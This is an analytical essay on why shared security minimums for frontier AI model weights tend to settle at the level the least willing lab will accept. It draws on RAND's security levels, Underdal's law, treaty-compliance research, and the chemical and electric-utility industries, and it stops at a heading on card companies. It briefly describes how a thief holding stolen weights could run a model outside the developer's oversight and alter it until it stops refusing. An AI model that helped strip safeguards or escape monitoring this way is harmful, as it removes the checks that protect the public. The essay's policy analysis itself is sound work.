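# Why shared security minimums settle at the level the weakest frontier lab accepts

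## What a shared security minimum for model weights is

A shared security minimum for model weights is a level of protection against theft that several AI companies agree, or are legally required, not to fall below. Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces its answers by running a user's text through billions of these numbers, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. The company that trained the model usually keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access, so customers can send text and get text back without receiving the weights.

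Companies and governments have tried several times to set a shared security minimum for model weights since July 2023, when seven AI companies made a joint pledge at the White House that covered their weights. The claim that such a minimum settles at whatever the weakest company will accept is ambiguous, because "weakest" can mean the company whose weights are easiest to steal or the one that objects most to strict rules, and these may not be the same company.

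### What a thief gains, and what a thief still needs

A thief who copies a model's weights skips training, which is the expensive part of building it. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation that interviewed more than 30 security and AI experts about weight theft, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the computing for GPT-4 at thousands of processor-years and repeated a rumour that the model was trained on more than ten terabytes of data. The thief also avoids having to work out the developers' own improvements in method. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that the thief saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more counting talent and infrastructure.

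A thief who has the weights still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure its designers fix before training. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A model whose weights fill terabytes will not run on a laptop, but a criminal group can probably rent suitable machines and a state probably owns them. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is small, many researchers and engineers need it, and any of them could carry it out in their head. A thief might also infer it from the weights, though Nevo cautions that this does not always work completely. The thief also needs some expertise in machine learning. None of this would delay the most capable attackers for long, because a group that can get terabytes out of a guarded company seldom lacks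 the means to use them.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. While the developer alone holds the weights, it can watch how people use the model, refuse requests and close accounts. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found and banned users in 2026 whose work with the model could have supported biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes this partly to Claude running on a system Anthropic oversees. Someone who holds the weights can run the model out of the developer's sight and alter them until the model stops refusing. CBS News describes this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A thief is in much the same position, except that the public does not also have the model.

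The developer also cannot take back a stolen copy. A company can replace stolen passwords, but copied weights keep working for the thief and anyone the thief passes them to. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It points to a Meta language model that spread online in early 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. A stolen copy loses value as other companies train better models, but the thief can still use it in the meantime.

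In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the Reuters journalist Alexandra Alper reports few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. OpenAI and Anthropic more often complain that Chinese companies train their own models on the outputs of American ones, which imitates a model without access to its weights. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare, though, because many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

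RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to protect than the architecture or the training data. The file is so large that someone copying it has a fair chance of being noticed, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. So companies can make progress towards a minimum for weights, even though meeting it is difficult.

### Who would have to accept a minimum, and in what form

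RAND defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most capable models at the time of its development, and a frontier lab is a company that develops such models. Which companies qualify changes as models improve. In the autumn of 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, asking for data on attempts to access their weights. According to Alper, he warned them that a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click.

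Those five are a reasonable list of the American frontier labs, but companies elsewhere also keep weights secret. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have published the weights of many of their models, and RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. But Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. A minimum that only American companies accept does not affect how well Alibaba guards those weights.

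The forms of a shared minimum differ mainly in how much they depend on the companies' consent. A pledge is a public promise by each company, and a company that breaks it usually risks little more than its reputation. An industry standard is a list of security measures, written by a body of companies and specialists, that auditors can check a company against. A code of practice is closer to law. Public authorities organise the drafting and companies decide whether to sign, and signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets a legal duty. The European Union has one for general-purpose AI models. A law applies to every company it covers, whether or not the company agrees. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, is an example. From 1 January 2027, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws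 through AI model weights*, it obliges large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against theft of, tampering with and unauthorised access to their weights. A government can also make security a condition of its own purchases, but a company that can do without government customers can ignore the requirement.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) think the form of a security minimum affects its level. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study, they examined how American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security rules, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and rated four possible arrangements for AI. They expected a high level of security from standards that government enforces by law, a medium level from conditions on federal purchasing, a medium-low level from certification run by the industry,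 and a low level from self-regulation with some government help. They reason that a voluntary scheme has to keep companies in, and strict requirements drive them out. The more secure arrangements also burden companies more, and the researchers accept that companies may follow rules they helped to write more faithfully than rules from a regulator. Nobody had yet built any of these arrangements for AI when they wrote, so the ratings are forecasts by analogy. They are good evidence that voluntary schemes push the level of security down, but not of how far.

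Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to them as a business decision.

### The least protected lab and the least willing lab

A thief who wants a certain capability can take it from any company whose model has it, so the public's exposure to theft depends on the least protected lab with a comparable model. RAND makes the same point about copies within one company, where a thief can get the weights from a less secure copy however good the main defences are. A badly guarded company whose models trail the best by two years offers a thief much less. The rule is only approximate, because a thief may want a particular company's model or take whatever opportunity turns up, and in those cases better security at the other labs still helps.

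Under a consensus rule, a minimum passes only if every participant accepts it, so it can be no stricter than the least willing lab would accept. The strictest requirement a company would agree to is its acceptance limit. A company can have a low limit for reasons unrelated to its current security. It may think the danger is small. Mitch and colleagues quote Meta's chief AI scientist, who in 2023 called fears of societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous". It may also worry that strong protection would slow research, because it means cutting systems off from outside networks and letting fewer employees near the weights.

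An invented example shows how the two can differ. Three companies hold equally capable models, and their protection is rated from 1 to 5, as on RAND's scale, with 5 the strongest.

| Company | Current practice | Acceptance limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 4 |
| Birch | 3 | 3 |
| Cedar | 2 | 4 |

Ash, a young company with poor security, would accept a strict rule if its rivals had to follow it too. Birch has the best security of the three but does not want to be told to do more, so it refuses any minimum above grade 3. A thief would target Ash, but Birch's refusal limits what the negotiators can agree on. If they settle on grade 3 and everyone complies, Ash rises two grades, Cedar rises one, and Birch changes nothing. The easiest copy to steal then has grade 3 protection instead of grade 1. In general, the easiest target ends up at the minimum or at the lowest current practice, whichever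 is higher, provided that every lab takes part and none relaxes its security.

Ash and Cedar could set a minimum of grade 4 without Birch, which would make their own weights safer. But Birch, the lab least willing to accept that minimum, would still be at grade 3, and a thief could steal an equivalent model there more easily than from the other two.

The two properties can influence each other. Mitch and colleagues point out that a lab may hold back from spending on security if it believes its peers are not spending, so poor practice at one lab can lower what another will accept. A binding minimum might ease that worry, which is one reason a lab's acceptance limit can be above its current practice, as Ash's is.

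### Three measures of a minimum

Judging a real minimum means comparing what the text requires, what the signatories already did, and what the expected attackers call for.

The text is sometimes unclear about how much security it requires. A duty to maintain "safeguards against theft" could mean stopping an amateur who has guessed a password or stopping a foreign intelligence service, which costs far more. A text sets a specific level only if it names the attackers to be stopped, or lists the measures in enough detail for someone to work out which attackers they should stop.

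Current practice is harder to establish because labs publish little about it. RAND accepts that they have good reasons, since some details would help an attacker. But even basic facts are missing. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) drew up questions for the labs about how many Chinese nationals with access to weights they employ, and whether they have any policy of notifying the US government if they suspect a foreign-linked theft. The labs' published safety policies draw on a variety of security standards, which makes the companies difficult to compare.

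The most specific recent evidence is a Financial Times report from December 2026. According to Gupta's summary in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The report relies on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the rating, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3. Her statement makes the rating believable, though outsiders cannot check it.

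The labs appear to be preparing for attacks by states. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from American intelligence agencies. The head of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence on such threats and so has a commercial interest in the claim, says that foreign spies target big technology companies the same way they target countries. RAND designed its levels 4 and 5 with state attackers in mind.

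Suppose every signatory were slightly below level 3. A minimum at level 2, however clear, would change nothing on the day of signing, though it would stop companies from later cutting their security below that level and would bind any careless newcomer that joined. A minimum at level 3 would require every signatory to improve its security but would still fail against a determined state. A minimum at level 4 would protect against most ordinary state operations, but it would be so far above current practice that the least willing company might well refuse it.

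The expected attackers can also change after the companies have signed. As models become more valuable, more governments have reason to use one of their few top-priority operations to steal them, so a minimum that was enough at first can become too low.

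## How consensus rules give the least willing party control of the level

In a 1980 book on how countries managed fishing in the north-east Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal first worked out the idea that the most reluctant party sets the level of a joint agreement. The idea became known as the law of the least ambitious program, and *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) quotes his statement of it in full. The law covers cases where all the significant parties must agree before anything can happen and they judge a proposal only on its own merits. In those cases, Underdal wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

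He derived this from three assumptions: a decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, each state judges a proposal by the consequences it expects, and each state cares only about its own gains and losses. Suppose negotiators make a proposed rule stricter one step at a time. Each state goes along until the rule would leave it worse off than no agreement. The least enthusiastic state reaches that point first, and its refusal blocks any stricter rule for everybody. So the agreed level cannot be higher than the lowest acceptance limit among the parties. It can be lower, and the talks can also collapse, because parties sometimes fail to agree even on terms that would benefit all of them.

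This argument doesn't depend on what the parties already do, so the distinction between the least protected lab and the least willing one also applies to states. A state that overfishes today might accept a tight quota if its neighbours did too.

Underdal allowed that arguments, payments and political pressure can move a reluctant party, though he thought the process favours those who oppose new action. In 1998 he added that only a pivotal party, one the agreement cannot do without, has a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force even though the United States had repudiated it, so even a superpower is not always pivotal. An AI lab with one of the best models is probably pivotal to a security minimum meant to stop theft, while a lab whose models are well behind probably is not.

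### Five labs on a 100-point scale

Five imaginary labs show how much the limits matter. The scale runs from 0 to 100, with 100 the strongest protection.

| Lab | Current practice | Acceptance limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 |
| B | 35 | 35 |
| C | 50 | 65 |
| D | 60 | 75 |
| E | 70 | 90 |

Unlike Ash in the earlier example, lab A is both the least protected lab and the least willing one. If all five labs must agree, the minimum cannot go above 30, because A refuses anything stricter. At 30, A has to improve by 10 points from its current 20, and the other four need not change. If no lab would accept more than it already does, the minimum would be 20 and no lab would have to change. So the complaint that a shared minimum only records what the worst lab already does is right only if that lab will accept nothing stricter.

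Changing who has to agree, or what they give up by agreeing, changes the results considerably. The last column assumes that every lab keeps to the agreement and none relaxes its security.

| Arrangement | Minimum | Labs that must improve | Lowest protection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 30 | A | 30 |
| Three votes out of five bind everyone | 65 | A, B, C, D | 65 |
| C, D and E agree among themselves | 65 | C, D | 20 |
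| All five must agree, and A and B get help or more time | 50 | A, B | 50 |

The majority vote reaches 65 because lab C, in the middle, now decides, and only D and E would support anything stricter. But A would have to rise 45 points, and it would leave instead if it could. Majority voting therefore needs an authority that can bind the losing side, which for companies usually means a law. The European Union had such authority over its members. Hovi and Sprinz report that talks in the late 1980s about catalytic converters for small cars stalled while every government had to agree, and that an ambitious rule became possible once the Union moved to majority decisions. They add that other factors helped.

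*Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (Victor, 2006) proposed overcoming Underdal's law in climate agreements by cutting the number of participants and choosing the important ones. Going ahead without A and B applies the same remedy. In the example, this gives the same minimum as the majority vote, but it leaves A at 20 and B at 35. A thief can still target those two labs because they have made no commitments.

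Help works by raising the lowest limits. Lab A may refuse 50 because it cannot afford the staff or rebuild its systems in six months. With money, shared tools or a deadline two years away, A might accept 50 and B might accept 55, and then the minimum can be 50. Payments can also work indirectly. When European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, Britain was the least ambitious. The other governments compensated Britain's allies until it stood alone, and Hovi and Sprinz say it then chose to make concessions. Similarly, once B has accepted help, A could have to explain why it is the only company refusing.

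### Vague wording lets each party keep its own level

Negotiators who cannot find a number that everybody accepts can leave the number out. Suppose the five labs agree to maintain "strong and appropriate security". Lab A reads this as 20, lab E reads it as 70, and all of them can sign without lying. Nobody has to change, so the least secure lab is still at 20, which is 10 points below the exact minimum of 30 that A was willing to accept. The vague text also lets labs get worse, because a lab that slips from 50 to 40 can say that 40 is appropriate.

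Still, negotiators may have good reasons to choose vague wording. They may not know each other's limits, or they may want to commit publicly now and settle the details later. Whether the details get settled depends on who is responsible for writing them and whether the least willing party can block that too.

Treaties have the same problem. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s restricted the fortification of certain Pacific islands but did not define terms such as "naval base" and "fortification". Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that this made Japan's breaches there harder to establish. The treaty was much more exact about ships. It allowed battle cruisers to be converted into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers weighed closer to 36,000. The exact limit did not prevent cheating,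 but it let anyone who could learn a ship's weight recognize a breach.

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 was loose in a different way, because it set a shared goal for global temperature but let each country write its own contribution. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, quotes the political scientist Robert Keohane and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer, who thought that the agreement's vagueness and discretion would tempt many governments to limit what they did. Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, asked whether 195 states could agree only because the text required so little of them. He and Astrid Dannenberg had run laboratory experiments on this sort of negotiation, in which groups chose a goal that was too weak for their own good, pledged less than the goal needed, and contributed less than they had pledged. The experiments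 cannot predict how large the gap would be among AI labs, because people in a laboratory are not governments or companies, but they suggest that results can fall below even a weak agreement after it is signed.

The climate talks also ended up with a consensus rule by default because, according to Barrett, the parties could not agree in 1995 on any other way of deciding.

### Why full compliance can be a bad sign

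A promise may not have worked even if every signatory keeps it. In the early 1990s a group of scholars found that states mostly comply with their treaties even when nobody punishes violations. They concluded that states usually breach treaties because of unclear terms, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that help and discussion are better remedies than sanctions.

Downs and colleagues objected that states choose which treaties to sign. They imagined a school board member who goes to concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 percent. She counts about the same number of wrong notes in both and decides that rehearsals make no difference, overlooking that the orchestras with less practice switched to easier pieces. States similarly avoid treaties they expect to break, so a good record of compliance may only mean that the treaties are easy to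 comply with.

"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In its example, two states each start with a 100 percent tariff on the other's goods and agree to cut it. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper treaties need heavier punishment. The threat of a two-period trade war is enough to hold a 5 percent cut in place, but even the threat of a permanent trade war can hold only a cut of about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern should carry over to any agreement where a member gains by cheating while the others comply.

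The historical examples from Downs and colleagues mostly fit. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed increases of 50 to 70 percent in nuclear weapons, which roughly matched what both sides already planned. Most cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which limited those chemicals. A plan to protect the Mediterranean Sea won consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. The treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe and the later cuts in strategic weapons are harder cases for them, because these were deep and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows what it would have done without the treaties. That may well be true, but it also shows how hard it is to measure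 a treaty's depth. Barrett similarly complains that nobody ever observes business as usual, so nobody can easily tell what the Paris agreement changed.

All five labs would comply with a minimum of either 30 or 20, but the minimum of 20 would achieve nothing. An auditor would report in both cases that all five met the standard, and could distinguish the two cases only by knowing each lab's practice before it signed.

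### Strict terms or many signatories

Strict agreements tend to lose members, so negotiators often seem to face a choice between a strict treaty with few members and a lenient one with many. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) shows why countries may not join when nobody can compel them to. In one of its examples, each country that acts pays 4 and provides a benefit of 3 to every country, including itself. A country that acts alone loses 1. If two countries act, each receives 6 and pays 4, so each gains 2. Neither wants to leave, because the other would then stop as well. A third country has no reason to join, because it already receives 6 for free and would pay 4 to get another 3. With five countries, two sign and three ride free, although each would gain 11 if all five acted.

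In another of Barrett's examples, acting costs a country 149 and gives every country a benefit of 1. Acting is worthwhile only if 150 countries do it, and all 150 sign because the rest would gain nothing by continuing if even one left. Each ends up only 1 better off. Barrett finds that, in general, nearly every country joins when there is little to gain, and only a few join when there is a lot. The Montreal Protocol got close to full membership partly because its members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

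Barrett warns against applying this to companies without care. Companies can sign a contract that a court will enforce, so their agreement doesn't have to be self-enforcing, as a treaty does. But where the law forbids cooperation between competitors, they may not be able to negotiate openly at all. A public pledge by AI labs is neither a contract nor a treaty, but it has the same weakness as a treaty, because anyone can decline to join.

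Barrett's later work was more favourable to lenient agreements. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett, 2002) finds that countries will often do better with a treaty that everybody joins, set at the best level that keeps everybody in, than with a strict one that only some join.

In Harstad's model of climate bargaining, each member gives the others' interests a weight w when it decides what to contribute, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as its own. The largest group that holds together has 1 + 2/w members, and each member's effort is proportional to w multiplied by the number of other members. If w is 1, three countries join and each makes an effort of 2 units. If w is 0.1, 21 countries join and each still makes an effort of 2 units, so the total effort is seven times as large.

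This depends on there being more countries to recruit. In the same formula, all five labs join once w falls to 0.5, and each makes an effort of 2 units. If w falls to 0.1, there is no sixth lab to join, and each lab's effort drops to 0.4. Harstad finds that the lenient approach is better when there are many potential members and few who would take part whatever the terms. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so asking less of them would soon stop attracting more members. The formula assumes that all members are alike, which the labs are not, but the shortage of recruits does not depend on that assumption.

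Breadth matters more against theft than it does for the climate, though. A ton of carbon saved in one country helps the climate even if another country saves nothing, whereas against theft the easiest lab to rob matters most. By that test, the lenient agreement among all five labs, which ends with A at 30, is slightly better than the strict one among C, D and E, which leaves A at 20. But if A's and B's models are both far behind the others, the strict agreement is much better, because the models a thief wants then have protection of at least 65.

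Negotiators may not have to choose so starkly between strictness and membership. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, by Bernauer and co-authors, describes a school of thought which holds that states avoid this dilemma by fine-tuning a treaty's design. Harstad mentions one such design, in which willing countries promise more than reluctant ones. Among the five labs, this would raise some of the stronger ones but leave A no higher than 30, so it suits climate agreements better than preventing theft. Downs and colleagues answered "We do not know" to what is in effect the question of whether negotiators must trade strictness against membership.

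### What happens if the talks fail

Hovi and Sprinz argue that Underdal's law covers fewer cases than people often assume, partly because many bodies decide by majority. They cite a database of international environmental regimes in which the written rules called for unanimity or consensus in 47 percent of cases, but parties used one or the other in 79 percent. The rules provided for a qualified majority, such as two-thirds or three-quarters, in 22 percent of cases, and parties decided that way in only 8 percent. This gap weakens the objection, since an industry body whose constitution allows majority votes may still avoid outvoting its largest members.

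Their second, deeper objection is to Underdal's assumption that each party does as it likes if the parties do not agree. Often a previous agreement stays in force instead, and then a veto protects it. The main wildlife treaty requires a two-thirds majority both to ban trade in an endangered species and to lift the ban, so just over a third of the votes can keep a ban in place. In the UN Security Council in 1990, any permanent member could have stopped the sanctions against Iraq from starting. Once they had started, any permanent member could stop them from ending, so control had passed from the member least enthusiastic about the sanctions to the most enthusiastic.

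A unanimity rule can also block the least ambitious proposal, for the same reason. In 1996 and 1997 Britain led a group of governments that wanted to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice, but their proposals failed because changing the treaties required every member's agreement.

A binding minimum of 30 that only a unanimous vote could lower would be hard for the labs to weaken, because E could veto any reduction. The protection disappears if A can leave. Hovi and Sprinz limit their point to cases where parties cannot leave in practice, but a company can drop a voluntary pledge whenever it is willing to take the bad publicity.

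The default also affects what each lab will accept. Lab A refuses anything above 30 because it can stay at 20 if the talks fail. If a government credibly threatened to impose 60 by law unless the labs reached their own agreement, A would compare each proposal with 60 and might well accept 50. World trade law changed its default. Under the old rules, either party to a dispute could block the panel's report. Under the rules that came into force in the 1990s, a report takes effect unless the members reject it by consensus, so one party can no longer block it. Downs and colleagues believe that states would not have accepted the deeper commitments of that period without the change.

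A small lab that depends on a rival for computing or investment may not dare to use its formal veto. Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, similarly calls consensus in the world trade system organised hypocrisy because its members have very unequal power.

Hovi and Sprinz also show that the order of voting can change the result, as long as a rejected proposal cannot be voted on again. Suppose the five labs will vote on minimums of 25 and 30, and that A prefers 25 but would accept 30 over no agreement. If they vote on 30 first, A can veto it, knowing that the others will then accept 25. If they vote on 25 first, E can veto it, and A will then accept 30. The order affects how high the minimum is set within the range that every lab accepts, but neither order can produce 31.

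### When a lab gains from a high minimum

So far every lab has treated security as a cost. Economists who study professional licensing have found that members of an industry sometimes want high standards. Leland's 1979 paper *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* examines markets where buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. Good sellers cannot charge for quality that buyers cannot see, so quality falls, and a minimum standard can help. But Leland found that a profession or industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, because a high standard keeps some sellers out and lets the rest charge more. According to a more cautious summary on the website Healthcare Economist, a professional group usually sets the level either too high or too low.

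Leland's result would apply to AI labs if a group of them could write a security standard that others had to meet in order to sell, for example as a condition of government contracts. Customers cannot inspect a lab's security. But most of them are buying a model's answers, and a theft of its weights would do them little direct harm, so they might not pay extra for better protection. Leland's group also acts as one to maximise its joint profit, whereas a group of labs that needs every member's consent can set a standard no higher than its least willing member will accept. That standard could still be too high for newcomers.

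Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain that a single company might want a rule that costs it money because it can profit if its rivals' costs go up by more. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, describe the advantages of raising rivals' costs over selling at a loss to drive them out of business. The threat is more credible, the rivals do not have to leave the market, and the gains can come quickly. They trace the idea to a 1968 analysis of a case against an American mining firm over the negotiation of higher wages. A firm that needs few workers per ton can gain from a wage rise that hurts rivals who need many.

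A minimum of 65 would require no change from Lab E, which is already at 70, while Lab A would have to climb 45 points, probably by hiring scarce specialists and slowing its research. E might support 65 even if it thought theft was unlikely, because the rule would burden its rivals. But the five labs decide by consensus, and A and B will refuse, so E would have to ask a government to impose the rule or persuade large customers to demand it. Labs that want to raise their rivals' costs are therefore likely to lobby for laws and take little interest in pledges.

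A lab sincerely worried about theft might lobby for the same law, so lobbying alone does not show a lab's motive. Whether the lab supports a minimum above its own level is only slightly better evidence. Lab E is at 70, so a minimum of 80 would cost it money, but even if it only wanted to burden its rivals, it would accept that cost as long as it expected theirs to rise by more. Lab A would have to climb 60 points and E only 10, so E might support 80 out of worry about theft or to burden its rivals.

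## What shared minimums achieved in four older industries

Underdal's law applies to parties that can block an agreement, and industries differ in how many of their firms can do so. American chemical companies wrote a common code for themselves, and a company that disliked it could leave the trade association. Electric utilities wrote their own security standard until a federal law made such standards compulsory. Card companies wrote one for shops, which could refuse it only by giving up card payments. Nuclear utilities inspected one another while a federal regulator watched. These cases show how the level of a minimum changes with the power to refuse it, although only the chemical industry has a careful study comparing firms that joined with firms that stayed out.

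### Chemical companies set their own targets

Responsible Care began in October 1989, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body for chemical companies, made it a condition of membership. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 percent. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. According to Nash, who has compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, such codes appear only in industries that the public or the government distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe.

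The programme contained more than 100 management practices, but none limited how much a company could pollute. One asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. A company could meet it by using less paper in its offices, as King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but when King and Lenox published their study in 2000, it had never expelled anyone, partly because competition law often restricts how far rivals can punish each other.

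Almost any chemical company could accept a minimum like this, because it could choose a target close to what it was already doing. King and Lenox wanted to know whether the programme reduced pollution anyway. Some scholars expected it to, because executives would be embarrassed in front of their peers and companies would learn from each other. Others thought bad performers would join to hide among the good ones, and members would promise improvements without making them.

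King and Lenox could test this because American law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They followed 246 chemicals at 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, until 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. The programme had 130 of these companies as members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities. All the other chemical companies were the comparison group.

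Companies that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. But after 1990 members improved no faster than they had before the programme, while non-members began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by drawing the attention of campaigners and officials to the companies outside it.

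The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that the programme did not help them. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would make them look dirtier at the start and leave them with fewer easy cuts. None of this is evidence that membership made companies improve faster.

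*Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) found collective-action problems in Responsible Care, since each company could benefit from the industry's better reputation while leaving the work to others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so no single company has enough reason to make it work.

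The industry eventually made the programme stricter. A defender of Responsible Care replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later cited, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with directly contributing to the improvement. If that is right, members accepted stricter rules once outside researchers had published evidence that the lenient version was not working.

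### Electric utilities decided which of their assets were critical

A power failure in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Utilities then set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote voluntary rules for keeping the grid running. Mitch and colleagues report that some companies did not fully follow them. In 2003 NERC added a voluntary standard for cyber security. The grid's largest blackout happened the same year, and NERC asked Congress for the power to make its members comply.

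The Energy Policy Act of 2005 let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approve mandatory cyber security standards for the grid, as FERC's *Cyber and Grid Security* explains. NERC still drafts the standards, with the industry taking part. FERC can reject a draft or order NERC to change it, and once FERC approves a standard, every utility it covers must follow it.

In 2006, NERC submitted eight critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards and asked utilities to interpret all of them using "reasonable business judgment". In American company law, courts applying the business judgment rule do not second-guess a company's directors unless they acted fraudulently, in bad faith or with gross negligence. NERC's guidance cited those court decisions and said that utilities should have a significant degree of flexibility. A utility that had decided, after some thought, that better security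 was not worth the money could therefore have claimed to be complying.

FERC approved the eight standards in January 2008 but ordered NERC to remove the phrase before audits began. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) argued that directors look after their shareholders, whereas an attack on one utility can affect the entire grid. FERC accepted that utilities needed room to choose suitable measures and could consider cost, but it wanted to judge those choices by whether they protected the grid.

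About 70 companies, officials and others commented on FERC's plans. NERC agreed that the phrase should go. The Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, said it had only meant to let companies choose how to comply, not whether to. Tampa Electric wanted to keep the phrase, or at least something equally flexible, because otherwise utilities might have to buy expensive controls that did not make them safer. FERC replied that nobody had explained how that would happen.

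FERC also removed wording that let a utility skip certain measures if it documented its "acceptance of risk". For example, a utility could leave an unused network port open if it judged the port insignificant. Entergy, a large utility, objected that senior managers had long accepted such risks. FERC answered that the practice was not necessarily suitable under mandatory rules, because a risk that one company accepts may fall on others. It kept a narrower exception for technically unworkable measures, if the utility documented the problem and obtained approval.

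This is good evidence that an outside authority can raise a minimum that an industry has drafted for itself. The industry's draft had given companies two ways to keep their existing practices, and FERC closed both over the objections of some utilities. But FERC left another problem in place for the time being. Under the first standard, each utility identified its own critical assets, meaning the facilities and equipment whose loss would affect the reliability of the grid, and most of the other standards protected only computer systems connected with those assets.

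In April 2009 Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry about what utilities had declared for the second half of 2008. *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante 2009) reported that only 31 percent of the separate companies that answered had identified even one critical asset, and only 23 percent had identified a critical computer system. Assante did not find these overall figures alarming in themselves, because most small companies own nothing the grid urgently needs. He was more worried that only 29 percent of owners and operators of power stations, and fewer than 63 percent of owners of transmission lines, had declared a critical asset.

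Assante thought the method was partly to blame. Engineers design the grid to survive the failure of its most important single component, so by their usual reasoning few individual components are critical. But someone who breaks into a network can misuse every device in a substation at once, or in several substations. Assante believed many utilities had started by assuming nothing was critical and then added items. He suggested starting with everything on the list and removing an item only after showing that it was not critical. The figures show that a compulsory minimum can have little effect if companies decide what it covers. They do not prove that any utility was evading the rules, since a company could honestly reach a short list by traditional engineering methods.

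NERC later proposed seventeen uniform criteria for identifying critical assets, according to FERC. For the next version, NERC (2012) dropped companies' own risk assessments and classified systems by the impact of losing them. In April 2012 FERC set a deadline of 31 March 2013 for standards that fully met its 2008 order, so even with legal power over the industry, it expected to wait more than five years for what it had asked for. A 2019 federal audit, which Mitch and colleagues cite, found that the standards still did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards body. There is little public evidence on how well utilities now withstand attacks, so the clearest measured results are about paperwork and coverage.

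### Card companies set terms that shops could not refuse

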